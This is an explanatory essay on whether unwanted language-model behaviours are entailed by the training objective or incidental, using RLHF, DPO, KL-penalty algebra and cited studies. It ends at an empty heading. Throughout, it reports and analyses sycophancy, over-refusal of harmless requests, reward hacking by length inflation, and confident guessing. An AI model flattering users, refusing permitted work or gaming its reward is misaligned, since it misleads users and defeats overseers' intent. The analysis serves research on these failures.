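# Does an unwanted AI behaviour follow from the training objective, or is it incidental?

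## The steps between what a developer wants and what a model does

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in several stages to turn it into an assistant. The resulting assistants do much of what their developers hoped for, but they may also flatter users, refuse harmless requests, give overly long answers or lean to one political side, which the developers did not want. Some of these behaviours may follow from what the training rewards. Others may be accidents of the data, the scoring, the algorithm or the model that the training began with. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the stages fit together.

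Answer length is a good first example. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on prompts from a public chat dataset, using a second model to score its answers. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, rose from 77.2 to 90.6, and its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Nobody had asked for longer answers, and the reward formula contained no term for length.

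The higher score did not depend on longer answers. Li and colleagues ran the training again with one change: they multiplied each answer's reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to the other answers sampled for the same prompt. This time the model scored 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, almost the same length as before training. After the ordinary training, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, but its score there fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

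The extra tokens came from somewhere between the developer's wishes and the finished model, and there are quite a few places to look.

### The target and the written rules

The first step is an alignment target, a description in words of what the developer wants the model to be or do, such as "helpful, honest and harmless". A description like this leaves a lot unspecified, including which of two helpful answers the model should give. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints two helpful answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence, and the other is a small document with headings, bullet points and a closing rule of thumb.

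Developers therefore write longer rules. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Companies also write instructions for raters, the people (or, increasingly, other models) who judge answers during training. Omissions in these instructions can lead to unwanted behaviour. If a company tells raters to reward completeness but doesn't mention brevity, the ratings will favour long answers, whatever the developer intended. Outsiders can rarely check this step. Lambert, who has trained several open models, writes that we don't know exactly how the Model Spec translates into data collection.

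### The starting model

Pretraining comes before anyone rates the model's answers. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts it to predict each next token. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining reinforces every token equally, regardless of quality. The model learns opinions and styles that are common in the text along with the grammar and the facts.

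Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller, curated set of prompts with good answers. Afterwards, the model replies to questions instead of continuing them. It also picks up habits from the answers it imitates, which often were not written by a person. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT data for the chat version covers about 2.15 million prompts, and the team replaced some older answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 favoured caveats or bullet points, a model trained on its answers could pick up the same habit.

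The starting model for a training stage is the model as it was before that stage. Papers also call it the base policy or reference policy, where a policy is a model treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. If the starting model already showed an unwanted behaviour, the later stage alone cannot explain that behaviour, although the stage may have strengthened it.

### Preference data and the reward model

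Demonstrations show a model one good answer. Preference data adds comparisons, in which a rater marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, so the raters' tastes enter the data directly. *Large Language Models*, a plain-language overview for engineers (2026), lists the narrow population of raters as a limitation of the early work. A narrow group could tilt a model's politics without anyone intending it. Lambert describes a similar cause of flattery. Preference data can reinforce agreement with the user if it gives too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate.

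Preference data can favour longer answers even when nobody has decided that longer answers are better. Ettinger and colleagues built their preference pairs in two ways. In the first, a GPT model judged the answers, and such judges tend to favour longer ones. In the second, they took an answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) as the winner and an answer from a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) as the loser, on the assumption that the large model is usually better. But large models also write more. In a fifth of the pairs, the winning answer was longer by at least 538 tokens with the first method and by at least 564 with the second.

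Since people can't score every answer a model produces during training, developers use preference data to fit a reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that many different reward functions explain the same preferences. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort doesn't solve this problem. If the fuller answer usually won and was usually the longer one, a score that tracks content and a score that tracks word count will fit the data about equally well. The evidence suggests that real reward models track length to a considerable extent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that longer responses accounted for much of the reward improvement in this kind of training.

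### The optimising algorithm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score now stands in for the developer's written description of the target. It is the training objective, the mathematical quantity that training actually increases. Wherever the score differs from the target, training can raise it without producing what the developer wanted.

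If the algorithm pushes on the reward alone, it tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert's examples of optimisation gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in an extremely wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ):

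training objective = average reward − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

The penalty is large when the new model gives high probability to answers that were very unlikely under the starting model. The parameter τ, which many papers write as β, sets the penalty's strength. A small τ pushes the model strongly towards high reward, and so towards any quirks of the reward model, while a large τ keeps it near the starting model, including any quirks that model had.

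Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one, with the starting model as the baseline. DPO takes less compute, partly because the model doesn't have to write fresh answers during training. It does not protect against biased pairs. Ettinger and colleagues, who used DPO, report that models often learn the length bias together with the intended signal about quality.

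For some tasks, a program can do the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model earns its reward when its final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, or when its code passes a set of tests. The score then doesn't depend on raters' taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers still have to decide what to reward, since they may care about style or length as well as correctness and must choose how much each counts.

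A halfway option for open-ended questions is to have a language model check each answer against a written list of criteria (a rubric). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training run of this kind in which answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. The link is a correlation, but a checklist of things to mention would plausibly favour an answer that mentions everything.

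Two developers with the same objective can get different models because training algorithms have biases of their own. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Li and colleagues used, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who traced part of the growth in answer length, especially for wrong answers, to how GRPO calculates its updates. The original version averages over the tokens of each answer, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, even though the reward function gives no credit for long wrong answers.

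The choice of prompts matters as well. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, gave longer answers when trained with a related algorithm on a mixture of two datasets. When it was trained on only one of them, ViRL39k, its answers became much shorter. Whether RLVR makes a model more or less verbose can therefore depend on the training set.

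### Chance and the system prompt

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and which answers the model samples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Runs that differ only in the seed can produce somewhat different models, so careful experimenters repeat each setting with several seeds. Lamparth and colleagues used four seeds per setting in their main length experiment. If a behaviour appears under one seed but not another, and both models do equally well on the objective, then the objective did not require the behaviour.

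The last step happens after training. Whoever runs the assistant usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's first message. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, but it affects every answer. One line asking for thorough explanations, for example, could make an otherwise terse model give longer answers. Outside testers of the product see only the combined effect of the model and the prompt, so they may well blame training for behaviour that the prompt caused.

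### Four behaviours

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. For example, an answer might repeat a user's mistaken date for a battle or describe their weak poem as superb.

Verbosity is length beyond what the request needs, so a long answer is not necessarily verbose. Ettinger and colleagues found the extra length useful on reasoning tasks. Verbosity is therefore harder to measure than length, which only requires counting.

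Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, typically because it looks like a harmful one. A common example is a programmer who asks how to kill a computer process and gets a lecture on violence.

Political lean is a systematic tilt towards one side in answers to political questions. A single answer can't establish it, because the tilt is a pattern across many answers. Measuring it also requires a standard of neutrality, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

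For each of these, researchers can estimate the share of answers that show the behaviour (the behaviour rate) and then ask which step in the chain changes that rate.

### Why the source matters for the repair

A behaviour is contingent if some model could do nearly as well on the same objective without it, and entailed if none could. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can fix the cause of a contingent behaviour without changing the objective.

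Olmo 3 gives a fairly clear example. Ettinger and colleagues found the length bias in their preference pairs, so they filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs to keep the two answers within 100 tokens of each other. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers but scored lower on some benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, where longer working helps. The team accepted the loss because its own testers almost uniformly preferred the model with shorter answers. After the final round of reinforcement learning, however, the model with length control did better than the one without it. The team guesses that, for the 7-billion-parameter version, shorter answers made better use of the fixed 8,000-token limit during that round.

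Such a filter won't help with a behaviour that the objective entails. Suppose the objective is the approval of a particular group of raters, and those raters really do like to hear that they are right. Cleaner data from them will only teach the model to agree with them more precisely. The developer has to either reward something else or give up as much of the objective as it takes to bring the behaviour rate below a stated level.

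Mistaking either kind for the other wastes effort, and even a fix that works can do damage elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the same reward model that Li and colleagues had used, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, while scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the harm. Li and colleagues reported no comparable loss from their multiplicative version of the penalty, but they judged their chat models on chat benchmarks, which could easily miss this kind of harm.

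## What it means for a behaviour to follow from an objective

A behaviour is contingent, roughly, if some model could do nearly as well without it. A test needs a number for each of the phrases "nearly as well" and "without it". The first number is the tolerance, which is how far a policy may fall short of the best score and still count as near-optimal. It might be one point in a thousand or one in five. The second is a threshold, the highest behaviour rate at which a policy still counts as going without the behaviour. It might be zero, or high enough to allow the behaviour now and then.

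The objective entails the behaviour above a given rate if every policy whose score on the objective is within the tolerance of the best shows the behaviour above that rate. If at least one of these policies does not, the behaviour is contingent at that rate.

### Three policies

Suppose a reward model gives each policy an average score between 0 and 1, the unwanted behaviour is padding, and only three policies exist.

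| Policy | Score | Padded answers | Shortfall from the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 80% | 0 |
| B | 0.89 | 20% | 0.01 |
| C | 0.70 | 0% | 0.20 |

At a tolerance of 0.02, A and B are near-optimal and C is not. A and B both pad more than 10% of their answers, so the objective entails padding above 10%. B pads fewer than half of its answers, so padding above 50% is contingent. A developer who wants a near-optimal score therefore has to accept some padding, but not as much as A produces.

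The choice of tolerance matters a great deal. At 0.005 only A qualifies, and the objective entails padding above 50% as well. At 0.20 even C qualifies, and padding is contingent at every rate. Reporting the cost of removal avoids having to settle on one tolerance:

cost of removal at rate r = best score of any policy − best score of any policy with a behaviour rate of r or less

Here, reducing padding to 20% worsens the score on the objective by 0.01, and reducing it to zero worsens the score by 0.20. The objective entails that a behaviour occurs above a given rate exactly when reducing it to that rate would worsen the score by more than the tolerance. Readers who know these amounts can therefore apply their own tolerance.

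Real developers never have the full list of policies, and the score lost by reducing padding depends on which policies are listed. For example, a product could answer each prompt with B or C at random. An even split pads 10% of answers and scores 0.795, so reducing padding to 10% lowers the score by 0.105 instead of 0.20. The verdict at a tolerance of 0.02 stays the same, because the mixture can use C for only about one prompt in twenty and so still pads about 19% of its answers. A less obvious policy might change that verdict.

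### Sets of equally good models

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an objective encourages unfairness if the unfairness is present under every optimal policy. One of their examples is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the imagined cohort, race affects which high school a student attends and the school affects the grades, while gender affects neither. A predictor could still use gender, but maximum accuracy doesn't require it, so the objective doesn't encourage that unfairness. If the predictor sees the high school, however, the most accurate predictions will depend on race through the school.

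Everitt and colleagues consider only exactly optimal policies, and they acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. No trained language model is exactly optimal, so it is hard to apply the definition without a tolerance. Statisticians already had a tolerance of this kind, which *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) traces to Leo Breiman. He observed in 2001 that many models can perform about equally well even though they differ in which variables matter, and he called this the Rashomon effect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. If the reference is the best policy and a score replaces the loss, this is the set of near-optimal policies in the definition above.

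In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the same source, and they show how much those predictors can differ. Their simplest case is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. The early curves are practically identical, but at the peak the ten-day disease has about 30% of the population infected at once and the two-day disease less than 5%. A forecaster who fits the early data and predicts a huge peak has picked one good fit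 among many, perhaps because of where the fitting procedure started.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failures, in which the best predictor for the training data must have the defect. They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors' examinations, some of which may not have been visible in the photographs, so the most accurate predictor for those photographs would have to use it. In the terms used here, the training data entail reliance on ink, even though that is unwanted in a diagnostic tool.

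A failure that follows from the training task should appear in every predictor trained the same way, while behaviour that the task leaves undetermined should vary between runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The training task evidently did not determine how well a classifier handles pixelation.

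### Naming the objective

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes that a Rashomon set depends on the loss function and the dataset as well as on the tolerance. A policy is therefore near-optimal only with respect to a particular loss function and dataset. This matters for language models because several things in the chain from the developer's wishes to the finished model could count as "the objective".

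Careful experts might judge the three policies' answers against the developer's written target and give A 0.80, B 0.88 and C 0.87. At a tolerance of 0.02, C is then near-optimal, so padding is contingent at every rate for the target. The reward model's scores still entail padding above 10%. Both verdicts are correct, so the problem lies somewhere between the target and the reward model.

A behaviour can also follow from one part of training but not another. If the training objective includes the KL penalty, a policy is penalised for dropping a habit of the starting model, so that habit can follow from the full objective even if the reward alone does not favour it. The algorithm can also favour behaviours that do not follow from the reward, as the original GRPO did with long wrong answers.

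Whether false statements follow from the objective depends on which objective is meant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Roughly, a base model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with errors. Arbitrary facts are especially hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, so errors are contingent for the target "make no false statements". But that model would fail at the pretraining objective, which is to match the distribution of the text.

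Even this entailment holds only for the models that developers can get from realistic training sets. A model that matched the error-free text perfectly would make no errors, but learning to match it would take a prohibitive amount of data. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines near-optimal policies relative to a stated class, which might be every possible policy or only those that a particular training pipeline produces. A claim that an objective entails a behaviour should also state which class it covers, and a developer usually wants to know about the policies they could train.

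Kalai and colleagues argue that errors persist after pretraining because of how most benchmarks award points. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right, and every policy with the highest possible score guesses. The size of the gain depends on the question. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so abstaining lowers the expected score by less than 0.003 points per question. If we tolerate a shortfall of 0.01 points, the scoring allows blind guessing about birthdays but doesn't require it. When a guess would be right a third of the time, abstaining loses 0.33 points, and the scoring requires guessing at any reasonable tolerance. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was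 more than 50% likely to be right.

The birthday case also shows that a contingent behaviour can still be likely. Training that continues for the sake of small gains in score could nearly always produce a model that guesses, even though an honest model would score almost the same. If a behaviour is contingent, the developer can remove it with little loss in score, but it won't necessarily go away on its own.

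### What refutes entailment

A behaviour does not follow from an objective if even one near-optimal policy lacks it. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how closely each model's assumptions about men's and women's jobs tracked American employment statistics, and found correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. If models within half a percentage point of the best accuracy count as near-optimal, the task does not require a correlation above 0.3. It may still require a weaker one, because no run fell below 0.26.

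Among the models treated as equally accurate, the rank correlation between accuracy and stereotyping was only 0.08. This is a useful check on the tolerance. If the behaviour had risen steadily with the score even within this group, the tolerance would have been too loose, and the runs with less of the behaviour might have been slightly worse models. A sensible minimum for the tolerance is the variation in score between runs that differ only in seed, since smaller gaps are mostly noise.

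To say that an objective entails a behaviour is to make a claim about the policies that score well on it, so a low-scoring policy can neither refute nor support the claim. Policy C never pads, but at a tolerance of 0.02 its score is too low for it to be a counterexample. A low-scoring policy that does pad would not be evidence that the objective entails padding.

The good score also has to hold on new prompts. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a rule can almost always meet any standard on data its designer has already seen. Their example is a lender's rule that approves everyone who repaid in the old records and everyone in the new ones. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and treats all groups alike on the new ones, but no lender would use it. The equivalent for a chatbot is a policy that stores concise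 answers to the test prompts and pads its answers to everything else. Testers therefore have to measure both the score and the behaviour rate on new prompts.

Even testing with new prompts can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Shihab and colleagues construct an environment with M branches where every policy earns the same reward and acts unusually on just one branch. An auditor who checks n branches can identify the policy with probability at most (n + 1)/M, so 100 checks among 1,000 branches succeed at most about 10% of the time. But if each check reveals a lot about the policy, auditing can be easy even with an enormous number of candidates. The limit also matters less for padding, since a habit that rare hardly changes the average, than for a behaviour that does harm even when it is rare.

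### What establishes entailment

A behaviour follows from an objective if every near-optimal policy shows it, so examples alone can't prove this. The best support is a mathematical proof from the objective. Without a proof, the claim can still be supported by a wide search that fails to find a good policy without the behaviour.

American discrimination law has long dealt with the same asymmetry. Laufer and colleagues describe how the law applies when, for example, a lender's model approves fewer women than men. The lender may reply that the gap is necessary for predicting defaults accurately, which is a claim that the gap follows from the objective. The rejected applicant can defeat this defence by producing another model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such a model almost always exists, and that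 the law should therefore require developers to make a reasonable search for one.

A failed search for a better model is stronger evidence that none exists when the search would probably have found one. Laufer and colleagues show that finding a fairer model without losing usefulness is computationally intractable in the worst case, but they argue that this should rarely be an obstacle in practice. In some of their tests, generating alternative models at random reduced the fairness gap on new data, sometimes with no loss of usefulness. Their models only accept or reject people. A language model can vary in far more ways, so there is more room for a good alternative to exist, but a search could also miss it more easily. Ten failures across different datasets, starting models and algorithms, all scored on the same objective, would be considerably better evidence than ten failures of one training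 recipe with different seeds.

Repeated runs can produce the same behaviour for reasons unrelated to the objective. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different seeds and turned each into several reward models. They then used these reward models, which were about equally accurate on held-out preference data, to train chat models. About 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, with little difference between the preferred and the rejected answers. After training with three of the five reward models in one comparison, roughly 50% of the chat models' answers contained lists. Since the other two reward models fitted the preferences about as well, the preferences probably do not entail such heavy use of lists.

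Summaries, by contrast, grew longer under all five reward models, which rules out the seed as the cause. The cause could be the preferences or something else the five models had in common, such as their architecture, the source of their pretraining text or the particular preference dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all five extrapolated wrongly in the same way once the summaries no longer resembled the training examples. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, whereas training against the combined reward models doubled the length. Similarly, a behaviour that survives data filtering may come from the starting model that the filtered and unfiltered runs share.

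In another experiment, which used different documents and rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The comparison is loose because the documents differed, but it suggests that whether summaries get longer or shorter depends on what the reward measures.

If changing the objective removes an unwanted behaviour, that is no evidence that the behaviour was incidental to the old objective. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It can earn more reward by shifting users' opinions, since someone in an emotional state may click more predictably. Their remedy is to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive to shift opinions, but the old objective may still have entailed manipulation.

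Similarly, Li and colleagues added a length factor to their reward, which removed the extra length without lowering the benchmark score, so the length was contingent for that score. The right test for the original reward is to score the shorter answers with the original reward model, without the length factor, and see whether their scores fall within the tolerance of the long answers' scores.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

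Developers also ask about particular training runs, such as whether a model would have padded its answers if its preference data had been balanced. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities that make such questions precise. The probability of necessity is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred.

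Nobody can do the same training run both with and without the cause, so these quantities usually can't be observed directly. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives limits on them from data that people can collect. Suppose that 90% of models pad when the preference pairs favour long answers, and 30% pad when the pairs are balanced. Then in at least 60% of runs, the model would pad with the biased pairs but not with balanced ones. That share can't exceed 70%, because 30% of models pad even with balanced pairs. The probability that the biased pairs are both necessary and sufficient for padding is therefore between 0.6 and 0.7.

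A cause can be sufficient without being necessary. If the starting model pads its answers heavily and the preference pairs also favour length, either might be enough to produce a padded model. A developer who balanced only the pairs would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the pairs don't cause padding. Ablations that remove one ingredient at a time can lead to this mistake, and removing both together would expose it.

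Entailment resembles sufficiency. If an objective entails padding above 10%, getting close enough to the best score is sufficient for that much padding, whatever the seed, data order or algorithm. Getting that close need not be necessary, since a badly trained model may pad as well. Entailment differs from Pearl's definitions, which compare what happens in a run with and without a cause, because it covers all the good policies in a class, including those no training run has produced.

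### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draw a similar-looking distinction between tractable and fundamental problems with RLHF. Better methods could address tractable problems within RLHF, while overcoming fundamental ones would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft and several of their cases as marginal.

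A behaviour can follow from the training objective even if the problem is tractable, because fixing it may mean changing the objective. Casper and colleagues call biased raters a tractable problem because developers can select and train raters better. But new raters produce new preference data, and so a new objective. The old objective, the approval of the old raters, may well have entailed the bias. Casper and colleagues also class the loss of variety in a model's answers as tractable, because other forms of reinforcement learning could preserve it, but an objective that rewards only the highest-scoring answers can entail that loss.

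Casper and colleagues classify reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model, as fundamental because it will always be possible while the reward model is imperfect. This doesn't show that the objective entails reward hacking, because that would require every high-scoring policy to exploit those errors, not just some.

They discuss sycophancy both under raters' biases, which they consider tractable, and under the human tendency to be misled, which they consider fundamental. This seems right, since a model might flatter because these particular raters like flattery or because any human rater can be fooled by it. Dividing problems into tractable and fundamental helps a developer planning a repair see how much of the method to replace, but it doesn't settle whether a given behaviour follows from a given objective.

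### Redescribing the target

A sceptic could object that people can get whichever answer they want by choosing how to describe the objective. Suppose critics complain that a company's assistant pads its answers. The company replies that its target was always "helpful answers of suitable length", so padding can't follow from it. If the critics then complain about flattery, the company says the target also included sincerity. Any unwanted behaviour becomes incidental once somebody writes its absence into the target. A critic could likewise insist that the real target was "whatever raters approve of" and declare the same padding inevitable.

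The target has to be fixed before the test. D'Amour and colleagues borrow from earlier work the idea of a contract, an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave, which specially designed tests can prove false. For a chatbot, the wording alone is not enough, because "helpful" leaves a scorer free to favour either B or C. The tester also needs to settle in advance who scores the answers, the scorer's instructions, the prompts, the tolerance, and the threshold for the behaviour rate. The developer may revise the target later, and often should, but the revised target needs its own test, and the verdict on the old wording stands.

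Holding the target fixed doesn't show that it was well chosen. Laufer and colleagues hold the dataset and the prediction target fixed in their analysis, but acknowledge that a plaintiff in a real lawsuit could challenge both. Similarly, someone may accept that a behaviour follows from a company's stated target and still conclude that the target is a bad one.

The objection is stronger against verdicts about the target than against verdicts about the reward or the preference data, which are formulas and files that nobody can quietly reword. Most unwanted behaviours will be contingent for the target, since the developer wrote it to describe a model without them, except when parts of the target conflict. A developer who wants a model to answer every harmless question and never to help with a harmful one may find that some questions look the same whether or not the person asking means harm. Any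 policy will then refuse some people who mean no harm or help some who do, however the target is worded.

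## Proof from the objective itself

A search for a good policy without the behaviour can fail for years without proving that no such policy exists. For some objectives, the search is unnecessary because algebra gives the best policy exactly. This is true of the usual RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, if training can give each answer any probability. Real training can't quite do that, but the idealised result is a useful starting point.

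### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting model, π(y) its probability under some new policy, and r(y) its reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the new policy gives, using natural logarithms. The objective is therefore

score of π = average under π of [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

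To get the best policy, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

The rescaling constant Z is the average of exp(r/τ) under the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

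score of π = τ log Z − τ × KL divergence of π from π*

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. So π* alone has the highest score, and every other policy falls short by τ times its divergence from π*.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out which behaviours training will strengthen. (Their β is 1/τ, so a large β means strong pressure, whereas Dymetman's β is τ.) Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, so that the average of g is the behaviour rate. Then

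change in behaviour rate = covariance of g and exp(r/τ) under the starting model / Z

Since Z is positive, the rate rises exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens when answers with the behaviour have a higher average exp(r/τ) than answers without it.

The simplest case is a reward of 1 for every answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for every other answer. Training then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(1/τ), which is about 2.72 when τ = 1. A starting rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which become 2.72 to 1, or 73%. A starting rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which become 2.72 to 99, or about 2.7%. Smaller values of τ have much larger effects:

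| Starting rate | Best policy at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.2 | At τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

Rewards usually vary within each group of answers, so comparing the groups' average rewards can be misleading. Suppose a tenth of the flattering answers score 1 and the rest score 0, while every honest answer scores 0.5. Flattering answers then average only 0.1. If half of the starting model's answers flatter, the best policy at τ = 1 flatters in 42% of its answers. At τ = 0.1 it flatters in 94%, because the average of exp(r/τ) over the flattering answers then comes almost entirely from the few that score 1. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

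The paper also proves a version of this result for best-of-N sampling, in which the developer leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. This version needs no assumption about training. With the 1-or-0 reward, keeping the best of four answers raises the behaviour's rate from 1% to 3.9%.

### Calculating the cost of removal

The algebra also gives how far any policy scores below π*, including one with the behaviour removed. In the case that starts at 50% with τ = 1, the best policy shows the behaviour in 73% of its answers and scores 0.62. Reducing the behaviour to 50% lowers the score by 0.12, and removing it altogether lowers the score by 1.31. Every policy within 0.05 of the best score shows the behaviour in at least 58% of its answers, which no search could establish.

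When the behaviour starts at 1%, removing it completely lowers the objective by only 0.027, so at the same tolerance it is contingent. The rewards and τ are the same in both cases, but the classifications differ because the KL penalty makes the starting model part of the objective.

### Loss of diversity

A model can lose variety without any single answer getting worse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, when prompted for a uniformly random choice, pick the same option in more than 94% of calls, and traces this to post-training.

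Loss of diversity is the clearest example of an unwanted behaviour that follows from the KL-penalised objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive it by comparing two answers under the best policy. (They write β for τ.) The constant Z cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / τ)

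GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for τ. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring answer becomes e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other, so no user will ever see the lower-scoring one. A reward model will seldom give two equally good jokes exactly the same score, and even a gap of 0.01, which is probably noise, makes one joke about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

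This conclusion also holds for policies that are only close to optimal. If the two answers' rewards differ by 0.1, a policy that gives them equally often would fall about 0.05 short of the optimum. If we accept only policies within 0.01 of the optimum, the lower-scoring answer can make up at most about a tenth of the output.

When the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the two answers keep their starting ratio. If the starting model preferred one correct answer by 9 to 1, the best policy does too, whatever τ is. But the entailment is very weak here. At τ = 0.001, moving to an even split would lower the objective by about 0.0005, and dropping the rarer answer would lower it by about 0.0001. Both losses are within almost any tolerance. Without the KL penalty, neither change would lower the objective, since, as Dymetman points out, a policy that repeats one correct answer earns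 the same average reward as one that uses them all.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that was possible under the starting model keeps some probability. This is true, but a second joke with a probability of 10^-43 would practically never appear.

Another proposal is to change the kind of penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have relied too much on the usual KL divergence and overlooked alternatives that could preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues examined one alternative, in which the penalty averages over the starting model's answers instead of the new policy's. This changes the formula for the best policy, but equally rewarded answers still keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model, and a weak penalty still tends to concentrate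 probability on a few answers.

### Restoring diversity by changing the reward

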